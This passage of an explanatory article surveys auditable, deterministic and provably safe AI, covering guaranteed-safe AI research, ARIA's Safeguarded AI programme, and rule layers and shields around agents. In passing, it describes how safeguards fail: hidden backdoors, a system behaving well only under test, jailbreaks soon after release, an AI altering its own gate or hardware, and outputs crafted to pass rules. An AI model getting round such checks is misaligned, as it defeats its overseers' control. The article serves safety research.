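# Auditable, deterministic and provably safe AI: what the goal means and where its parts conflict

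## What "auditable", "deterministic", "provably safe" and "sovereign" mean

Auditable, deterministic and provably safe AI is a goal that some researchers, regulators and software builders set for AI used in work where mistakes can do serious harm, such as moving money or treating patients. An auditable system is one that people other than its maker can check. A deterministic system gives the same output whenever the input and the starting state are the same. A provably safe system comes with a checked mathematical proof that it keeps to a stated limit, under stated assumptions. A fourth word, "sovereign", often appears with these three and usually means that the state or organisation using the AI also controls it. These are four different claims, often about different parts of a product, though product pages tend not to distinguish them. A system can have one of the properties without the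 others.

### Learned systems and a payment agent

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules that another programmer can read. In most current AI, a training procedure instead adjusts numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a body of data. The weights then determine what the system computes. Such a learned system may have billions of weights, none of which states a rule that a person could read.

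A large language model is a trained system that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A separate step selects one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. After "This invoice is", the model might give "due" a probability of 0.6 and "overdue" 0.3. The software can always take the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chat products commonly do to keep their answers varied. With random draws, it will write "overdue" in about three runs out of ten, and the text after it may differ too.

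Engineers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The US defence lexicon at ai.mil describes this kind of agent as a program that relies on a language model for complex tasks involving planning and external tools. A firm might, for example, use an agent to pay its bills. The agent would read emailed invoices, look up each supplier and send payment orders to the bank. Besides the model, the product would include the firm's instructions, the code that connects to the bank, the logs and the employees who approve the agent's work. Someone who calls "the AI" auditable or safe may mean any of these.

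The firm will want limits. A precise statement of what a system must or must not do is a specification, and some limits turn into one easily. "No payment above 10,000 without a second signature" becomes: for every payment *p*, if amount(*p*) > 10,000, then at least two different authorised people have signed *p*. The computer holds every fact that the sentence mentions. "No payment to a fraudster" is another matter. No field in the accounts records who is a fraudster, and the answer can change overnight if thieves take over an honest supplier's mailbox. To state the rule formally, somebody would first have to write a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's payments affect its surroundings, in which "fraudster" had a definition. The firm can substitute something checkable, say "pay only accounts on the approved list", but then everything hangs on how accounts get onto the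 list. (Even the easy rule has a hole in it: two payments of 9,000 satisfy it where a single unsigned payment of 18,000 would not.)

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. If 3,000 randomly chosen invoices produce no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1% for invoices of the same kind. This offers little protection against a thief who writes an unusual invoice. A proof covers every case in its scope. Suppose that only one line of the firm's code can send an order to the bank, and that the program reaches this line only if the amount is at most 10,000 or two valid signatures are present. Then every order sent satisfies the rule, whatever the invoice or the model's output contained. Proving this doesn't require understanding the model's weights. It does require assuming that no other route to the bank exists, that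 nobody has forged a signature, and that the hardware runs the code as written.

### Auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation that typically compares a system with standards fixed beforehand. Auditability is whatever makes such an evaluation possible, including documentation, traceable data, access to logs and features of the design. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency (whether information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how the system reaches its outputs). It holds that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, although both help.

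Official definitions are similar. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance, process or both against transparent criteria. *Statement 4* of Australia's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", meaning the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout the system's lifecycle. It suggests logging, among other things, who modified the system, under what authority and why.

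Such an audit of the payment agent could show which version of the model was running on a given day, who raised the limit from 5,000 to 10,000, and who signed each order. It might well not show why the model picked one of two account numbers on an invoice, because the reason, if there is a compact one, is in the model's weights. A firm can therefore have a thoroughly auditable payment process around a model that nobody can audit in the same sense. It also matters who does the audit. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see a company's internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

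### Deterministic

In principle, the arithmetic that turns a text into a list of probabilities involves no chance. Chance enters when the software draws from that list, and engineers can remove it by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random-looking draws. In practice, some variation remains. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) notes that two identical queries to one model can return different outputs because of how graphics chips schedule and round their sums. The paper's own standard is that a rerun must match the first run bit for bit when the hardware type, software versions, sampling method and seed are all fixed.

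Builders of control software often mean something narrower by "deterministic". Fahey's *ArkEcho* proposes a layer of fixed rules that screens a model's outputs, and uses the word to mean that the same inputs under the same policy lead to the same outcome. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) treats the model as an unstable, random process that may propose conflicting actions in identical situations. It requires determinism only of a function *E*(*i*, *s*, *P*), which takes a proposed action *i*, the true state of the system *s* and the owner's policies *P*, and returns 1 to allow the action or 0 to refuse it. An auditor with a complete record can recompute that verdict, but can't count on the model to produce the same proposal again. A "deterministic" payment agent may therefore have a model that always gives the same output for the same input, or one whose proposals vary but are screened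 by a deterministic check.

A system can be deterministic in either sense and still be wrong. If a language model gives a wrong account number the highest probability, software that always takes the most likely token will pay the wrong account every time. So, at least for language models, switching off randomness need not eliminate "hallucinations", the fluent falsehoods they sometimes produce, although GNOSS's vendor page *Deterministic AI* promises that it does. Determinism also guarantees the same output only when the input is exactly the same. An invoice with one extra space is a different input, and determinism doesn't limit how much the output may change.

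### Provably safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro put the ambitious version of this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). However intelligent an AI becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, and cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof without anyone having to trust the AI that found it. (In 2024 a larger group set out a broader category, guaranteed safe AI, which includes this approach, as *Provably Safe AI* recounts.)

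Careful users of the phrase specify a property and list their assumptions. He and Yu's guarantee that an agent stays within policy holds only if every change to the system passes through their gate, an assumption they call "closed execution". *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) bases its guarantee on how several agents fit together. It aims to preserve invariants, which are conditions that must stay true whatever the agents do. The danger is that each agent sees only its own part of the state. Suppose the firm has a daily ceiling of 50,000 and runs two payment agents that each see only their own payments. If each sends 30,000, neither has exceeded the ceiling by its own figures, but the firm has paid out 60,000. A design that checks both agents' payments against one shared total can be proved to prevent this, again without any claim about the models'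 judgement.

Other writers use "proof" to mean something closer to a record. The "Justification Proof" in He and Yu's *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) is a structured file containing the proposed change, the context, the policies applied, a risk assessment, and the limits on any permission that follows. Several evaluators then examine the file and approve or reject it. He and Yu write, "A proof alone is a claim," which would be an odd description of a mathematical proof. Fahey uses "provable" to mean that the software logs each result with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that nobody has tampered with a payment log, but not that the payments were safe. Fahey concedes that the scheme depends on people defining "safe" clearly and that a superintelligent model could craft outputs that pass its rules.

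### Each property without the others

Software companies sometimes run their code through an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles a program's structure without changing its behaviour, so that rivals cannot read it. The scrambled program is as deterministic as the original, but an auditor who has only that version can run it and still cannot easily tell what it will do on untested inputs. If the author hid an instruction to pay any invoice with one particular ten-digit account number, testing a million random account numbers would have a one in ten thousand chance of triggering it.

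Suppose a firm has a rule to pay every invoice under 10,000 on the day it arrives, to the account printed on it. Anyone can read the rule, and the firm documents it, logs each use and gets the same result every time. But the firm would also pay anyone who sent a fake invoice under that limit. An auditor would spot the danger at once, but the firm would keep losing money until someone acted on the auditor's report.

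A system that uses randomness can still have provable guarantees. Suppose the firm sends each payment to a human reviewer with probability 0.1, independently of the others, using draws from a physical noise source that no one can rerun. If a thief cannot foresee or influence the draws, the chance that *k* false invoices all escape review is provably 0.9^*k*, which drops below 1% at *k* = 44. The proof does not guarantee that the reviewer will recognise a false invoice, or that the firm loses nothing before the first review. The firm can also make the process auditable by publishing the procedure and keeping full records. Reviewing exactly every tenth payment would be deterministic but less safe against this thief, because anyone who worked out the count could avoid review indefinitely.

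A proven limit can also apply to an opaque program. If the firm puts the scrambled program behind the two-signature gate, the proof about large payments still holds, because it does not depend on the program's contents. But outsiders still cannot check whether the program favours one supplier.

### The senses of "sovereign"

"Sovereign" refers to who has control, and writers disagree over who that should be and what they should control. Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) divides that control into data, compute (the physical machines), models and norms, and treats it as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) states more directly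 that the term has no settled meaning. Chile and Taiwan pursue sovereignty by investing in home-grown open-source models, while France and Brazil do so by building their capacity to regulate. Companies often use the word to mean operational control: running AI on their own premises, avoiding dependence on a vendor, and keeping hold of data and models.

Under a proposed EU regulation, the Cloud and AI Development Act, officials would grade how sovereign cloud services are in the national sense. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* describes the Act's four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. The levels depend on where data, staff and infrastructure are located, who owns and controls the provider, and the provider's software supply chain and exposure to foreign law. None of these criteria concerns whether the AI behaves safely or repeatably.

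Builders of "sovereign systems" use the word in yet another sense. He and Yu draw a "sovereign boundary", corporate or national, around the owner's data and the deterministic gate, and leave the language model outside it as a "foreign reasoning model". Desai likewise writes in *Sovereign AI Systems Require Deterministic Control*, "The model is interchangeable." In this sense, a firm could buy a sovereign payment agent whose model runs in another country's data centre, though the agent would hardly count as sovereign in the company sense that Stanford HAI describes. *Right to History* (2026) narrows sovereignty to one person's own hardware, and would entitle the owner to a complete, tamper-evident record of what an AI agent did there.

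In EigenAI, Alves and colleagues use "sovereign agents" to mean AI agents that judge prediction markets, trade, or manage a treasury. These agents move real capital by themselves, and outside parties with money at stake can rerun and check their steps. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "sovereign" in an older and more drastic sense, for an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range aims in the world without waiting for instructions. Bostrom contrasts it with an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next. People who built a sovereign in Bostrom's sense would largely have handed over command of the system, which is what a government that wants "sovereign AI" is trying to keep.

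### Who uses the words together

Mostly vendors and independent builders use these terms together. Desai wants sovereign systems under "deterministic control" so that agents are governable, auditable and safe. Irons, in *A Sovereign Intelligence Operating System running entirely on-device*, advertises a signed audit ledger and a deterministic arbiter that routes every request. GNOSS calls determinism the foundation of "Auditable AI". Zeichick (2025), in *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a page from the cloud vendor Oracle, covers only jurisdiction and data control. Pages like these are good evidence of how people use the words, but not that the products have the properties. Research preprints also use some of the terms, though He and Yu, for instance, work at OpenKedge and test their designs on its platform.

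No government or standards body appears to define the whole phrase, though a standard for a particular industry may do so. The closest text on an official site is *Europe’s Next Sovereignty Frontier*, a concept note on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission. It proposes "sovereign" models with bounded logic and auditable human oversight, but it reads as a member's contribution rather than Commission policy. Official bodies define the terms separately. Australia defines auditability, and NTIA defines an audit. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, quoted in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), defines EU digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" that stays open to global networks.

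## The case for proving that an AI system is safe

People who want proof that an AI system is safe usually begin with the weaknesses of testing. Before releasing a model, AI companies run it on a prepared set of questions (an evaluation, or "eval") and ask skilled users to provoke the worst behaviour they can ("red-teaming"). Both methods sample what the model does. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, points out that an eval can show that a fault exists but gives very little confidence that none does, because the next user may phrase a request in a way nobody tried. Users also build software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back in, which can be done in even more ways than there are possible questions.

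*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same complaint at greater length. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Somebody with access to a model could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Even sound test statistics stop being reliable when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human taking over, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate holds only while other drivers behave as they did during the test, and they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. The paper also raises the possibility that a system could detect when it is being tested and behave well only then, which more tests of the same kind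 would do little to rule out.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't want to abolish testing. They want a portfolio of methods, and they expect that the most capable systems will need a guarantee derived from an explicit model of the world as well. Their precedent is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they report, and a deeper theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. (Engineers presumably learned some of that theory from the bridges that fell down, which is not how anybody would like to learn about advanced AI.)

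### What a proof adds

For example, a neural network might control the pump for a tank that overflows above 10 litres. Each minute, an open drain valve lets out a tenth of the water, and the pump then adds up to 1 litre. If the tank starts a minute with *x* litres, and *x* is at most 10, it ends the minute with at most 0.9*x* + 1, which is also at most 10. So a tank that starts at or below 10 litres never overflows, provided the valve and the pump behave as described. Like the proof about the two-signature gate, this one holds whatever the network does and doesn't depend on its weights.

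Dalrymple wants AI systems to produce certificates, which are answers that come with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm them. People could then rely on a proof without trusting its author. For example, showing from scratch that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some work, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can multiply them to check, even if the person who supplied them is dishonest. Proofs about software are far longer, but checking them is still much easier than finding them. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. A developer could therefore have a powerful, untrusted AI search for proofs and use only those the checker accepts.

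Rivals could use this too. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Two governments that distrust each other's laboratories could agree on a specification and both run the checker on the same certificate. They would still need to know that the certificate belongs to the system that is actually running. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 successor to Dalrymple's document, lists this among the problems still to be solved.

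### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a specification and a verifier. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, such as "the network never orders more than 1 litre". Proving a claim about outcomes, such as "the floor stays dry", requires a mathematical description of how the pumps and drains behave. The world model has to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the danger.

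Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the developers' assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a learning system generates causal models, and people check whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. At level 4, the model is formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no explicit model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people it deals with.

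People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and checking that the system is safe in every case. The tank proof treats the neural network the same way, allowing for any command between nothing and 1 litre instead of predicting the next one.

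Under this approach, the AI itself can stay opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the rules of chess are less complex than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, engineers might be able to write a readable model of a power grid even if they couldn't extract a readable version of the neural network that runs it. The researchers concede that this is an empirical question and that the answer may vary by domain. They also respond to critics who think the world is too complicated to model at all, arguing that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. That argument may show that an accurate model could exist, but perhaps only in a form that no human auditor could follow.

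The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The 2024 paper ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Level 1 is a panel of human judges, and level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. At level 3, people write formal rules by hand for limited properties, as engineers already do for collision avoidance in robots. Level 4 uses formal logic but leaves a neural network to decide what counts as a pedestrian, for example. At level 5, AI assembles the specification from parts that people have audited, and at level 6, people write a comprehensive one by hand. Nobody yet knows how to write the higher-level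 specifications for a system as general as a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude open-ended goals such as "make the world as good as possible", because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have no incentive to go further.

The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification, on a scale from level 0 to level 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are increasingly disciplined tests. At levels 4 and 5, automated tools search for inputs that make the system fail, and at level 5 they also examine its internal state. The methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 also quantifies how much remains uncovered after a finite time. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability relative to the world model is never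 higher. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8 or above for a strong guarantee and think level 9 suffices for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the proof checker.

They admit that such guarantees currently take a great deal of specialised labour, even for simple properties of ordinary software. To reduce that labour, they propose training an AI on mathematics and computer science alone and only letting it add proved statements to a library. It would never learn to act in the world, so they expect it to become a near-expert prover without becoming dangerous.

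In operation, the AI proposes an output, the verifier checks it against the world model and the specification, and only approved outputs take effect. Monitors also compare the world model with incoming data. If an output fails the check or the data show that the model is wrong, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over. Switching the system off without a backup isn't always an option, since a car on a motorway, for example, still needs a controller.

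### The form of the guarantee, and a valve

Let *M* be the set of world models that the builders consider credible, and let *π* be the AI's policy, the rule by which it selects actions from what it has observed. The guarantee has this form:

for every *m* in *M*, P_*m*(harm | *π*) ≤ *ε*

In words, the probability that the policy leads to harm is at most *ε*, whichever credible model is true. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide the acceptable risk through collective deliberation. Their formal definition also allows a single world model to return a set of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support one figure.

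The proof about the tank assumed a working valve. Suppose instead that the valve sticks shut with probability 0.001 in each minute, and that we cautiously count every failure as an overflow. The valve works for 100 minutes with probability 0.999^100, or 0.905, so the chance of a failure is 9.5%. If *ε* is 10%, the verifier approves a plan to run for 100 minutes. But if the true rate is 0.002, the chance of a failure is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18.1%, and the plan should not have passed. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the proof assumes a more reliable valve than the one in the plant.

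So *M* has to include the worse rate. With both rates in the set, the bound for a 100-minute run is 18.1%, so the verifier rejects the run. It can still approve a 50-minute run, because 1 − 0.998^50 is 9.5%. Somebody then inspects the valve before the next run. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend approving limited periods like this, partly because shorter plans are easier to verify.

Requiring the bound for every credible model is stricter than requiring it only for their average. An engineer who gives the 0.002 rate a 5% chance of being true and the 0.001 rate a 95% chance would calculate an average risk of 9.95% for 100 minutes and approve the plan.

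The highest credible failure rate depends on the data. If the 0.001 comes from a single failure in 1,000 minutes of operation, the true rate could be as high as about 0.0047 at 95% confidence, and the chance of a failure in 100 minutes would then be 38%. A proof about physical equipment therefore still rests on statistics. Dalrymple and colleagues think that any safety method must assume something about the world, and that the advantage of a proof is that its assumptions are in writing, where a regulator can dispute them.

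Better engineering can fix a failed plan. If the builders add a second drain valve that could do the whole job alone, and the valves fail independently, the chance that both fail within 100 minutes is 0.181 × 0.181, or 3.3%, even at the worse rate. If the same grit can jam both valves, *M* must include the chance that they fail together, and the figure rises towards 18.1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *δ* in each step, then a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *δ*)^*n*. With *δ* at 0.001, this lower bound is 90.5% for 100 steps and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The system may still work for 10,000 steps, but a bound that low gives no reason to rely on it for that long.

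### Bengio's bounds: learning which models are credible

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the 2024 paper, has proposed learning the set of credible models from data. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, a neural network learns to estimate how probable each theory of the world is, given the data so far, and the estimates should improve as training continues. For the valve, the 0.002 failure rate might start with a probability of 5% and the 0.001 rate with 95%. Three failures in the next 1,000 minutes would raise the 5% to about 13%, and no failures would lower it to about 2%.

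In later work, Bengio and several colleagues derived bounds on harm that a system could compute for each proposed action while it runs. The system finds the probability of harm under every theory that still has appreciable weight, not just the most probable one, and uses the highest probability, or something close to it, as the bound. If the bound is too high, the gate rejects the action.

A theorem supports this rule. If the true theory is on the list from the start, and the system updates its probabilities exactly as the laws of probability require, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. (By the same theorem, a gambler at a fair table has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100.) For example, if 0.002 is the true rate and starts with a weight of 5%, a system that keeps every theory with a weight of at least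 0.05% has at least a 99% chance of never discarding the true rate, and so of never approving a plan based on the better rate alone.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The list must contain the truth, or a theory at least as pessimistic about the action in question. Exact updating usually takes too much computation, so the methods that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss approximate it, with errors that should shrink as the system gets more computing power. But an operator who knows that an error will eventually vanish still doesn't know how large it is now, so the paper's scale puts guarantees that hold only in the limit two or more levels below sound bounds.

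### Tegmark and Omohundro: proof down to the hardware

An AI that could alter the gate's software, or the chip it runs on, could get past any of these checks. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building the checks into the hardware, so that it would run only programs that pass. Their proposal draws on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. On such hardware, a payment program would need a proof that it never sends more than 10,000 without two signatures. If an attacker altered the program, it would not start without a valid proof for the new code.

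The proofs have to cover the hardware because attackers have already used it to break into formally verified systems. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows, which no proof about the software had allowed for. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's answer as a hierarchy. At the bottom are sensors, memory devices and processors simple enough for a proof based on physics, each with a procedure guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers combine these into larger systems and verify each system by verifying its components in turn. Where a neural network does a job that ordinary code could do, AI tools would extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as a program that a verifier can check.

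Some parts of the scheme would be useful long before the whole existed. Examples in the 2024 paper include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one place, stop after a fixed time or can be switched off remotely. These properties are far easier to specify than "do no harm", but proving them guarantees less. A chip that works only in one country limits where an AI runs but not what it does there.

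Tegmark and Omohundro subtitled their proposal "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, say only that guaranteed safe AI may be necessary, and allow that other routes to quantitative guarantees could exist.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme which attempts to make all this work. The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, published its original thesis in February 2024 and later revised it.

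The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" largely out of AI. Versions of the most capable existing models would help human experts write the world model and the specifications, and other versions would search for proofs. A training process would adapt a third model into a network suited to verification. Dalrymple aimed to show that such a system could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple had earlier wanted sound bounds, but the revised thesis already accepted estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that the method also searched for worst cases.

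Dalrymple's larger purpose was to change what rival powers would agree to. He argued that they might hold back from unconstrained superhuman AI if the wait required less than 15 years of research and constrained AI provided more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he put the prevailing view at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would shift it to 13 years and 6%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that much of the plan depended on persuading people.

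The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were starting work on applications in April 2025. The plan changed that November. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen nobody. The leading models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would "come online soon by default". The programme would instead broaden its mathematical tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the open internet for connections that once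 ran on dedicated wires.

ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in physical systems but let existing projects finish. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, those applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. This rationale depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says progress has since falsified.

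By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, in which she moves the £18 million to tooling and calls timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "less likely". Her new goal is to make society more resilient, beginning with software. AI agents now write code much faster than people can check it, and she wants other agents to produce machine-checked proofs about it at a comparable pace. As evidence that verified software can survive real attackers, she cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the core of the seL4 operating system, held up when a team of professionals attacked real machines, among them a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle is that the work of proving has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this.

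ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to the funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate partner attacks what they build. This fits the earlier argument for a portfolio, because the attackers may find weaknesses that the stated assumptions don't cover.

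ARIA has thus given up the political half of the original plan, at least for now. Its documents no longer describe how the world's AI developers would agree to deploy powerful systems only behind a verifier, but they still support the mathematical approach. Dalrymple and Ammann attribute the change to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, and neither reports that anyone tried to build the gatekeeper and failed. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among later applications, some of them with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much as in the 2024 design. But she warns that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She favours a learned certificate instead. A second network would be trained to compute a quantity that falls at every step until the grid settles, and a small, trusted program would check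 that it does.

The change of target affects the case for proof more than the loss of a treaty does. A verified firewall comes with a proof about a program that interacts mostly with other programs, which engineers can describe exactly. The firewall may keep an AI-assisted attacker out of a waterworks, but its proof wouldn't show that an AI running the waterworks will keep the water safe. Proving that claim would require a credible model of pipes, weather and people. ARIA dropped the funding round meant to test such claims in working systems, so the programme has produced no evidence against them and, so far, little for them.

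Ammann is also more open than the original thesis about how much still depends on the AI that does the proving. She writes that her approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A checker will reject a false proof from a dishonest agent, but it won't detect that a specification the agent helped write leaves out what the owners cared about.

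## The case for fixed rules around an unpredictable model

Many builders of AI agents put ordinary code between the model and everything it can affect, and seek determinism and proof only for that code, not for the model or the outside world. This rule layer is much easier to check than the model, since a payment policy, for example, may fit on two pages. *ConfGuard* (2026), a design for agents that plan machine maintenance, describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents that use tools.

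### From proposal to logged decision

A rule layer can check only proposals in a fixed format, so the model has to supply them that way. The payment agent fills in a typed action instead of writing "I'll settle the Harlow invoice now". A typed action is a record in which each field holds one kind of value: here, the supplier, the account number, the amount (8,400) and the invoice number (2231). The layer then looks up facts that the agent cannot alter, such as the approved accounts, the signatures on file and the invoices already paid. If every rule holds, it sends the order to the bank. Otherwise it refuses and reports which rule failed. Either way, it logs the action, the facts, the policy version and the decision.

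An auditor can later recompute the verdicts from the log without running the model, and a mismatch means somebody has changed the code or the log. The firm can also run last year's log through a stricter policy, again without the model, to see which payments that policy would have stopped.

The main alternative to fixed rules is to have a second language model review each action. *NOMOS* (2026) compared the two approaches on simulated airline tasks. A model first translated the written policy into rules, using 40 calls. After that, the fixed gate made each decision in an average of 3 microseconds without calling a model. The reviewing model took 347 calls over 250 simulations. Task success did not differ significantly between the two approaches, though the agent succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts with the gate.

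Blocking some of an agent's actions can help it finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added short Python checks on an agent's tool calls and on database state. Task success rose in some cases because the checks blocked wrong changes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and made the task impossible to complete.

### The conditions on a checker

The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 the Anderson Report, a study for the US Air Force, introduced the "reference monitor", the part of a computer system that decides who or what may have access to each resource. According to Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, the monitor must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that a current US security standard uses nearly the same words.

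For the payment agent, the first condition means that only the rule layer holds the bank credentials. The second means that the agent cannot edit the limits, the approved list or the rule layer's code. The third rules out a large language model as the checker, since nobody can analyse one completely.

The Air Force team arrived at these conditions after studying the usual practice, in which testers broke into a system and the vendor fixed the flaw they had used. The fixes usually introduced new flaws, which the testers soon exploited. The team concluded that repairs could not make a system secure if its designers had not built it to be secure from the start. People who favour rule layers make much the same argument against training a model to refuse one bad request after another.

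Even a small checker depends on the code around it. *Agenra* (2026) is a language for stating what an agent may do, and its core has proofs written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The guarantee still relies on unproven Python code that translates the policy, and on the software that carries messages to the core and dispatches approved calls.

### Shields: checkers that look ahead

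Some violations become unavoidable before any rule has been broken. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper is about keeping a system safe even while it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

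A shield checks a learner's actions against a safety rule, looking ahead to what could follow from each one. Its builders write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what must hold always, next or until something else happens. They also supply a rough model of how the surroundings respond to each action. A program then treats the problem as a game against the surroundings, which can respond in any way the model allows. The shield forbids an action only if the surroundings could then force a violation. It can give the learner a list of safe actions in advance, or correct an unsafe choice before it is carried out.

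Suppose the firm's account must never fall below zero, and the bank will collect 40,000 in wages on Friday. On Thursday the account holds 100,000 and the agent proposes a payment of 70,000. A check on Thursday's balance would allow it, because 30,000 would remain. Friday's wages would then take the account to −10,000, and the agent could no longer prevent it. A shield that includes the wages in its model blocks any payment that would take Thursday's total above 60,000. If a customer has promised the firm 20,000 by Friday but might pay late, the shield has to leave that money out of its calculation.

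Like the proof about the water tank, the guarantee holds however the learner works inside, but it depends on a world model that may leave something out. The model can at least be small. The model for the bank balance shield must include wages and other debits, but not what the firm buys or why. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and this simplified model, not on parts of the world irrelevant to the rule.

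### What the 2026 designs proved or measured

Three preprints from 2026 show that the evidence for rule layers is uneven. No outside group appears to have tested any of the three designs.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gate for AI agents that trade on financial markets. Compliance officers write their rules in English, and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving AI system, translates them into Lean. For each trade the agent proposes, the gate states the conjecture that the trade satisfies the rules, and it allows the trade only if the Lean kernel accepts a proof. It records refusals in an audit log. The US market access rule requires brokers to stop orders above preset limits before they reach the market. Rashie argues that a probabilistic filter cannot satisfy this rule, because even one that catches 99.9% of bad orders lets some through.

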